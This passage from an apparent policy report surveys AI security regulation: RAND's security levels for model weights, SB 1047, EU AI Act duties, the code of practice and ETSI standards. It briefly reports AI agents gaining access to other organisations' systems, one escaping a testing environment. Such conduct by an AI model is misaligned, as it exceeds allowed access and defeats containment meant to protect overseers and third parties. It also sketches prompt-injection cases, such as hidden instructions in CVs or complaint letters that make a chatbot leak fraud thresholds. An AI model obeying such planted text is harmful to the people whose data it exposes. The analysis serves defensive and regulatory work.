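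RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine classes. Four classes, with 15 routes between them, cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, taking over existing credentials, undermining the access-control system and bypassing the main defences. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI. The other four cover unusual ways of reaching data or isolated networks, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and people with inside access. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used most of the routes against real systems.

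Only five of the 38 routes are specific to AI, which supports the view that AI security is mostly ordinary cybersecurity. But RAND considered only theft and left out data poisoning and most prompt injection, so a broader list would include more attacks specific to AI. Eight of the routes were probably feasible only for the two most capable groups of attackers, so a company that prepared only for criminals could easily overlook them.

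| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it takes | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Standard commercial security products, multi-factor login | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Good practice applied everywhere, weights kept only on servers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying difficult | 2 |
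| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights | 8 |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 must also have all the protections from SL1 and SL2. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, because a thief could take a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly protected server instead of breaking into the well-protected one.

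RAND thought companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. These included reducing the number of people with access to the weights, moving all copies to a few monitored systems and hiring outside experts to simulate attacks. SL5 was not possible in 2024 because nobody could protect a model that interacted with the internet from the most capable states. RAND suggested that the necessary measures might take around five years and would probably need help from national security agencies. It gave no date for SL4, which may require companies to change how they set up their data centres.

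The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the measures in SL3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also said weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people could reach them, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a chip is working on it, had strong support but was not ready for this use in 2024.

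RAND described its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A legislator who made SL4 or SL5 mandatory would therefore be taking a side in an unresolved argument among specialists. SL2 would be much easier to write into a rule, but it does not cover insiders, which RAND considered one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

Work on the highest level has since moved from a list to a draft standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier companies. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which fits RAND's rough estimate of five years. The draft concentrates on measures that companies must start early, such as secure buildings, staff vetting and chips that can protect the weights even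 if an attacker controls the computer around them.

In the draft, weights stay in enclaves with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Frontier models can take up terabytes, so a slow connection is a strong defence. At one megabit per second, copying out a two-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) would take about 185 days. The same limit could prevent a company from training one model across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues have no firm solution. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

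*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's approach beyond weights to the know-how behind a model. It lists 44 attack routes and again uses five levels. Some of this know-how is short enough to pass on in a conversation, so limiting data transfers would do little to protect it.

### Where developers stand on the scale

The newest assessment, the spring 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, with a few measures from SL4. Anthropic, for instance, allows only approved programs to run, as SL4 requires. It also limits outgoing data, but through its network rather than the hardware SL4 requires. The essay does not explain how it reached the overall rating.

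Other estimates are lower. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Google DeepMind said only that it had reached SL2, according to the blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. The leading companies are probably between SL2 and SL3, and some have probably moved up since the earlier estimates. No outside auditor has published a rating, so all of these estimates are based on company disclosures and the inferences of well-connected people.

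An incident in April 2026 gives some reason to doubt the SL3 rating. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given to a contractor. SL3 should protect against the misuse of insider access, and a contractor's access is close to that. The essay mentions no theft of the model's weights, which would be much more serious than unauthorised use.

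### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill introduced by California State Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, would have made part of this advice law. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations, the same computing threshold as Biden's order. Before training, developers would have had to implement "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification.

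The protections had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded groups that often work for governments. This outcome-based requirement was demanding. On RAND's scale, defending against state hackers takes SL4 or SL5, and RAND had just reported that SL5 was impossible. A court would presumably not have called an impossible measure "reasonable", but developers could not have known in advance what level of security between SL3 and SL5 it would require.

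The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, write a safety and security protocol, hire outside auditors from 2026 and report safety incidents, including stolen weights, within 72 hours. The state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. These penalties applied only if the violation caused harm or theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer had weak security but nothing had gone wrong, the attorney general could still ask a court to order improvements.

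Supporters argued that the bill mostly required what companies had already promised. Wiener made this point about safety testing, and it applies at least as well to protecting model weights, which the White House and Seoul commitments both covered. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with two other professors, called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported it.

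OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that national security risks were a federal matter and that a state law could slow innovation and drive companies out of California. The national security argument was fair with respect to hackers working for foreign governments, since California has no intelligence service to warn companies about them. It was a weaker reason to wait for a federal law, because Congress was not close to passing a comparable one. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would hurt academics and developers who share their models openly. The legislature narrowed some duties to models still under the developer's control, which partly addressed her objection.

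Anthropic at first wanted the bill to punish developers for harm instead of letting officials enforce detailed rules beforehand. After amendments in August, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Punishing a developer after a theft can't bring back the stolen model, so rules that apply beforehand are easier to justify for protecting model weights than for many other risks.

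Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could therefore give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was deployed in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about AI systems and could keep up with the technology.

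None of these reasons directly addressed the cybersecurity clause, and the first two apply poorly to it. The most expensive models are usually the ones most worth stealing. Where a developer deploys a model also matters little once someone steals the weights, because the thief then decides how to use it. Newsom's third reason is stronger, given how much RAND's experts disagreed about SL4 and SL5. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier developers.

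### What the promises changed

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of whether companies kept their commitments to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

Model weight security had the lowest average, at 17 per cent. It covered cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of these three items, and eleven companies met none. Only Anthropic had disclosed an insider-threat programme, though all the companies had promised one.

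These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent protection could score zero. The companies had never promised to publish their security arrangements, and some signatories did little model development, so they had few weights to protect. But each item had at least one company that met it publicly, so companies could evidently make a general statement without helping attackers much. The low scores show that outsiders could not verify the promises, but they are only weak evidence that companies broke them.

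No study has compared companies' security before and after they signed. The seven companies that signed first scored 69 per cent overall, against 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September 2023. This difference doesn't show that signing improved anything, because the first group included most of the largest developers, which had more money for security and more reason to publish safety documents anyway.

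Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care and interviewed AI experts. They rated self-regulation low on the security it would achieve and on the likelihood that companies would comply. Its main advantage was the small burden on industry. These ratings are informed judgements, but they fit the compliance figures.

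The promises led more developers to publish frameworks that state a security goal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework, which recommends SL2 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks and SL3 for models that could significantly speed up AI research. The company adopted the goals of RAND's levels but did not commit to RAND's specific measures, so its recommendations are outcome-based and harder to check.

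Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but adds that the whole frontier AI field must adopt it. A company that adopted SL4 alone would bear the cost and slow its own researchers while its rivals did neither. British device makers had a similar problem with security spending.

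## The European Union's legal duties, 2024 to 2026

A law, unlike a voluntary commitment, also binds a company's less careful rivals. The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and covers any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. Article 15 requires security for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and Article 55 requires it for the most capable general-purpose models. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for digital products, including many AI products.

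| Duty | Who must meet it | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Usually the provider before sale, national authorities afterwards | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
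| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Usually the manufacturer before sale, national authorities afterwards | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |

For a large company, the maximum is the higher of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for breaching Article 15. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower figure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment, extends the lower maximum to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps.

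### Article 15 and high-risk systems

An AI system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, as it does for many uses in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must design a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level and keep it that way throughout its life.

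The European Commission's online copy of the legal text, *Article 15*, lists the attacks that a provider must address where appropriate. For software that ranks job applications, data poisoning could mean adding false records to the past hiring decisions the model learns from. In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with a ready-made component that the provider builds on. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake, such as a CV whose altered layout tricks the model into giving it a high score. A confidentiality attack might extract other applicants' details. The list ends with "model flaws", which could cover almost any other weakness.

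A provider would struggle to argue that Article 15 does not cover prompt injection, even though the article's list of attacks does not mention it by name. The list includes inputs designed to cause a mistake, and a CV with a hidden instruction to rank its author first is such an input. The article also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its outputs.

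It is much less clear how much protection is enough. If a filter catches 90 per cent of hidden instructions, the provider and an inspector could reasonably disagree about whether that is appropriate. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 requires no similar figure for security. It also requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but does not mention cybersecurity there. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

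Providers mostly carry out their own conformity assessments. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can currently require an outside assessor. For medical devices and other regulated products, the assessment follows the existing rules for those products.

After a sale, enforcement depends mainly on national authorities, and many governments were slow to set them up. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office supervises some systems itself, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. For these systems, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records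 and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

### Article 55 and general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it is capable enough to cause harm across the EU market. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. It also has a very short security duty, which is to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

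Physical infrastructure includes data centres, so a developer needs locks and visitor checks as well as passwords. *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the protection should cover the entire model lifecycle, if appropriate. Early protection matters because a model's weights are worth stealing as soon as training produces them, perhaps months before anyone can buy access.

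The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines. The Office can also restrict access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

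These powers do not allow the office to enter a data centre, although Article 55 covers physical infrastructure. Its right to enter premises concerns AI systems, not models, and applies only within the EU. It would have to judge the physical security of a data centre in Texas mostly from the developer's documents.

### The security measures in the code of practice

The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how companies can meet Article 55. A signatory first sets a security goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover at least insiders and groups without state backing. It must also cover "other expected threat actors" and take account of what the company's models can do now and are likely to do later. A developer that expects foreign intelligence services to target its next model should therefore include them. But each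 developer decides which attackers it expects, and it may phase in its defences as its models become more capable.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists 25 security objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. Samwald, Bengio and other outside experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter.

| Area | Objectives | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
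| General security | 4 | Multi-factor login, email filtering, rules for portable drives, regular software updates |
| Stored and running weights | 6 | A register of every copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, strong encryption, restricted entry to data centres |
| Software with access to weights | 4 | Security reviews of the code, limits on the rate of output, few people with direct access |
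| Insiders, including AI models | 4 | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes, checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | 7 | Simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, intrusion detection, a team that responds to alerts |

Some of these measures are precise, such as the requirement that encryption be at least 256-bit, with the keys in a dedicated security chip. Others leave the company more choice. It must use confidential computing only "as appropriate", and it needs regular outside security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, so a developer with a large security team could decide that it never needs one. This discretion over outside reviews is probably the code's biggest weakness, since outsiders had already been unable to check the promises companies made to the White House.

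The reporting rules partly make up for this. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must normally give the AI Office a report that explains its security goal, its measures and how they meet the goal. It must attach any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months. The office therefore gets much more information than the public did under the voluntary commitments, though most of it still comes from the company.

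Drafts of the code referred to RAND's security levels, but the final text describes the attackers directly and cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance. Its minimum goal is to stop attackers much like the criminals, spies and insiders that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. Signatories must tell the AI Office how far their measures align with relevant standards or guidance, but they don't have to reach a numbered level.

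The drafters also dropped fixed performance indicators. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained none and said not to expect any in the final version. It had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final safety and security chapter has ten.

Dropping RAND's levels was defensible, because RAND had not written its lists as a compliance standard. But it makes companies harder to compare, since two companies with the same security goal may protect their weights quite differently. With the levels, an outside expert could test a company's claim to meet SL3 against a published list.

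### What signing gives a company

A signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised standard is available. The AI Office already knows the code, while a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

Signing the code does not give a company the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the 2026 amendment confirms that such codes have "limited legal effect". The AI Office could accept that a signatory had followed the code and still find the company's protection inadequate.

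More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal did not exempt it from Article 55, which binds every provider of a model with systemic risk.

### The AI Office since August 2026

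The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received one, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some requests concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency. A misleading answer can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

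Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to other organisations' systems. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

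Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed in October that the EU AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and model monitoring. Euronews reported the cases under the headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

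Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. One reason for doubt is that the Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and OpenAI's agent had escaped from a testing environment. Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. If Article 55 does not cover unreleased models, a developer has no duty under it to protect its newest weights until it releases them. Recital 115 supports applying the duty before release, since it covers a model's entire lifecycle.

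The security clause in Article 55 also fits these incidents poorly, because it requires a company to protect its model from attackers, and in these cases the models were the attackers. The duty to reduce systemic risks seems a better basis for a case, and signatories have agreed to run models in sandboxes. The office has not yet had to settle these questions because it has only requested information, which is the mildest of its powers.

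### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It generally leaves out services that customers use only through a website, but it covers remote processing that a product needs to work. The law would normally cover an AI assistant installed on a laptop, but might not cover a chatbot that runs only in a browser.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also apply to products already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe incidents that affect the product's security. Manufacturers send the reports to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

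The manufacturer must also send a final report. It is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available for an exploited flaw, or within a month after the notification for an incident. Prompt injection may never be fully fixed, but a measure that only reduces the risk also starts the 14 days, so a manufacturer couldn't delay its report while waiting for a complete fix.

The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must provide security updates throughout a support period.

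Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1* reproduces the three conditions: the product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities must meet that Act's requirements for them, and the manufacturer's formal declaration must show that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires.

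The last condition prevents a manufacturer from ignoring attacks specific to AI. The European Commission's *Recital 77* calls for the manufacturer's risk assessment to consider outsiders' attempts to change how the AI system works, including by data poisoning. Accuracy and robustness remain separate duties under the AI Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The manufacturer generally has to go through only one conformity assessment procedure, the AI Act's.

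This shortcut takes effect on 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. Article 15 applies to hiring software and other listed uses nine days earlier, so a manufacturer relying on the shortcut may need another way to show compliance until then.

### The Digital Omnibus and the postponement

The high-risk duties, including Article 15, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes.

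The European Union gave two main reasons for postponing the original date. Technical standards and other guidance were late, including prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard for Article 15, and many member states had been slow to set up their authorities and their systems for assessing products. Lawmakers argued that without these in place, meeting the original date would cost companies much more than was justified.

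Industry also won some substantive changes. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, after nine hours of talks and a failed attempt in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The wiki attributes an exemption for machinery to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. Machinery will be covered mostly by its own safety law, but the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law by 2 August 2028.

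European data protection authorities warned that delay would be a step backwards, and civil society groups said it would weaken protection of fundamental rights, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's August 2026 Compliance Split*. Until the delay ends, people applying for jobs or loans will encounter systems that don't have to meet Article 15. The delay also rewarded governments that had missed their own deadlines.

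The case for postponing Article 15 is fairly strong, because a small vendor cannot easily tell what an "appropriate" level of security is without a standard or an authority to ask. But a missing standard does not always justify waiting. Article 55 took effect on time without one because the Commission had organised a code of practice instead. A code was easier to organise for a few large developers than it would have been for every high-risk use from hiring to medical devices, but interim guidance on Article 15 could still have helped.

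A second postponement would need another change in the law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties begin once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the current dates. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so Article 15 will apply in December 2027 even if prEN 18282 is late again.

If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Medical devices in the United States have a similar exemption.

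### A recruitment system and its dates

A hypothetical French vendor with 60 staff and a turnover of €20 million sells software that ranks job applications. Employers install the software on their own computers, and it sends each CV to a general-purpose model rented from a frontier developer.

| Date | Duty | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Protect the rented model and its infrastructure adequately (2 August 2027 if the model was already on the market) | Model developer |
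| 2 August 2026 | Answer to the AI Office, which can now impose fines | Model developer |
| 11 September 2026 | Report exploited flaws and severe security incidents | Vendor |
| 2 December 2027 | Meet Article 15 and complete a conformity assessment for a new or significantly changed system | Vendor |
| 11 December 2027 | Meet the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act for a new or substantially modified product | Vendor |
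| 2 August 2030 | Meet the high-risk requirements even for an older, unchanged system intended for public authorities | Vendor |

The National Law Review confirms that the high-risk duties for employment systems, among others, moved to December 2027. The vendor can do the conformity assessment itself because ranking CVs is not a biometric use. If the frontier developer built recruitment software on its own model and sold it, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, would supervise that software.

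The vendor could pay a fine of at most €600,000 (3 per cent of its turnover) for breaching Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act has no such cap for smaller firms, so its maximum fine for the same vendor is €15 million. Authorities must take a company's size into account, and a fine close to that amount is very unlikely.

If the vendor first sells the system in January 2028, it must meet Article 15 from the start, but if it launches in March 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting it. Correcting a spelling mistake in the menus would not end this exemption, but switching to a different model might well count as a significant change, which would.

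A major security improvement might count as one too. If the vendor rebuilt the software so that hidden instructions in a CV could no longer affect the ranking, the redesign could bring the system under all the high-risk requirements, including a conformity assessment. The vendor might therefore save money by keeping the weaker design.

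## Technical standards for AI security, 2025 to 2026

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of security, and technical standards should specify which tests a company needs to run and what result is good enough. Europe has one finished AI security standard, ETSI's EN 304 223, which was developed from British advice and is not backed by any EU law. Two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are still working on prEN 18282, the standard meant for Article 15.

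### From British code to European standard

On 31 January 2025 the British technology ministry, DSIT, published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. The voluntary code has 13 principles, one more than the draft DSIT consulted on in 2024. The added principle covers the safe disposal of old data and models.

ETSI issued a version of the code as technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025. Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* traces the specification to the British consultation.

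An ETSI technical committee can approve a technical specification, but a European Standard (EN) also needs a vote by national standards organisations. That procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and the organisations approved the text, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. The British code became a European standard in just over ten months, compared with 20 months for the code for consumer devices.

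Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 13 principles and 72 separate items in the April specification, and the December standard has the same number of each. More organisations had approved the December text, which gave it more authority but did not make it stricter. Its definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code", a phrase left over from the British original.

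### What the standard requires

ETSI divides the life of an AI system into five phases and assigns each principle to one of them. Each provision uses "shall" for a requirement or "should" for a recommendation, and a few use both. A company must meet every requirement to truthfully claim that it follows the standard, but it can skip recommendations.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Provisions with a "shall" |
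|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Train staff about threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Assess threats and manage risks; 4. Keep humans responsible | 26 | 18 |
| Development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test | 31 | 22 |
| Deployment | 10. Inform users and other people affected | 5 | 4 |
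| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates; 12. Monitor behaviour | 8 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 49 |

The ETSI standard is most lenient about maintenance, the phase in which most attacks on a working system would happen. Companies that run an AI system must log what it and its users do, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs, so a company could record a break-in, never look at the record and still comply. Similarly, companies must test a system before using it, but ETSI only recommends hiring independent testers.

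ETSI also divides the duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators run it, and data custodians control the data it uses. One company can have several roles. Dividing duties this way works well for tasks such as releasing updates, but some provisions cover people who will never read the standard. For example, end-users, including consumers, "shall" help protect sensitive data against unauthorised access.

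### What national adoption means

Publication of a European Standard creates duties for national standards bodies. They had to announce EN 304 223 by 31 March 2026. By 30 September 2026, they had to withdraw any conflicting national standard and either publish EN 304 223 as a national standard or endorse it.

None of this obliges a company to follow the standard. A German software firm can lawfully ignore the German edition, just as it could ignore the British code. Adoption does make the standard easier for buyers to use, because those in Lisbon and Helsinki can now cite the same text in their contracts. Under the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, authorities that cite standards to define their requirements should look first to national versions of European standards, though they must also accept equivalents. EN status therefore makes the standard more likely to appear in public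 contracts.

### A bank's chatbot under the standard

A hypothetical bank rents a language model and connects it to internal documents so that a chatbot can answer customers' questions about fees, mortgages and blocked cards. Those documents also include the fraud team's procedures and scanned letters from customers. An attacker sends the bank a complaint containing an instruction, in tiny white type, to quote the amounts that trigger a fraud check whenever anyone asks about transfers.

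The bank is a system operator and, because it adapted the system, probably a developer too. It tells a corporate client that it follows EN 304 223, and the client sends an assessor. ETSI has a separate document, TS 104 216, on how to check conformity, but much still depends on how the assessor interprets the provisions.

Permissions are the best place to start. ETSI requires the bank to give the chatbot only the access to other systems that it needs for its function, and to assess the risk of that access (provision 5.1.2-6). A good file would list every folder the chatbot can open, with a reason for each. The assessor could also log in with the chatbot's account and try to open the fraud procedures. If they opened, the bank might reply that the chatbot needs them to help customers whose cards it has blocked. The bank could make this argument because it decides what the chatbot's function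 is.

The bank must also design the chatbot to "withstand" attacks, unexpected inputs and failures (5.1.2-2). Its evidence would naturally be the report of its pre-launch tests. Suppose the testers planted instructions in 500 letters and the chatbot obeyed the instructions in three. Under a literal reading of "withstand", this chatbot does not comply, and almost no chatbot that reads outside text could, because nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection entirely.

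The bank's best defence is provision 5.1.3-1.3, under which operators choose controls based on their cost and the company's own risk tolerance. To satisfy it, the bank could show its threat analysis, the controls it considered, their costs and a statement of risk tolerance signed by senior managers. An assessor can check that these documents exist and that the bank acted on them, but has little basis in the standard for calling the tolerance too high. This is the largest gap in the standard, because a careless bank that openly accepts high risk might pass while a more careful bank fails for not meeting its own stricter policy.

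ETSI's provisions leave it unclear whether a bank must log changes to its system prompt. Provision 5.2.4-3 recommends a log, and a version history with names, dates and reasons would be enough. Under provision 5.1.2-3, however, developers "shall" keep an audit trail that covers how they manage prompts over time. An assessor could reasonably treat the log as compulsory on that basis, and a bank without one could reasonably argue that it had only declined a recommendation.

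To check the logging duty (5.4.2-1), the assessor might pick a conversation from last month and ask the bank to reconstruct the question, the documents the chatbot opened and the answer. The logs must support investigations, but ETSI sets no minimum period for keeping them and doesn't say whether "system actions" include every document the chatbot reads. If the bank deletes its logs after a week and finds the attacker's letter after a month, it can't learn which customers saw the fraud thresholds. It could still argue that it had logged everything, and that data protection law discourages it from keeping customers' conversations longer than necessary.

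Provision 5.1.3-2, which covers threats that the developer can't resolve, is the one most likely to embarrass the bank. The developer must tell the operator about these threats, and the operator must tell end-users. Prompt injection is one, so the bank has to warn its customers about it. An assessor can easily check whether the chatbot's page has a warning. But a detailed description of the risk is only recommended, and the bank's lawyers would probably prefer "this assistant can make mistakes". The assessor would then have to decide whether that wording communicates a security threat at all.

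An assessor could not fine the bank, even after finding against it on every point. Article 15 doesn't apply either, because the AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but not answering questions about fees. The bank must, however, tell customers that they are dealing with AI. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that this duty applied from August 2026 despite the delay to the high-risk rules. If the bank let the chatbot assess loan applicants' creditworthiness, Article 15 and the standard being prepared for it would become relevant.

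### prEN 18282, the draft for Article 15

The European Commission starts a harmonised standard by sending a request to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI. CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies, and since 2021 their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has handled the requests for the AI Act. Experts join the committee through their national standards body. Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft the standards, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

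A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone in a member country can comment, including people who don't belong to a standards body (European Trade Union Confederation, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025). The committee works through the comments, the national bodies normally vote again, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission then checks it against the law and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

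The scope of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* closely follows Article 15. The draft covers how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack or weakness that the article lists. A separate part covers threats to generative AI. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection.

The chapter on testing would probably be the most useful part for a vendor of recruitment software. It covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, leaks of confidential information and combined attacks by a red team, and it has a clause on acceptance criteria. The promised "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal are missing from EN 304 223. With them, a vendor and an inspector would not have to argue only about the meaning of "appropriate".

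The standard also lets a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This exception is sensible for a young field, but some vendors will use it to avoid many techniques they could implement.

Ordinary cybersecurity is outside the draft's scope, so a vendor could carry out every AI-specific test and still protect its server with an easily guessed password. EN 304 223 covers more of ordinary cybersecurity, including access control and incident plans, so a vendor might sensibly use both documents.

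### Why the draft ran late

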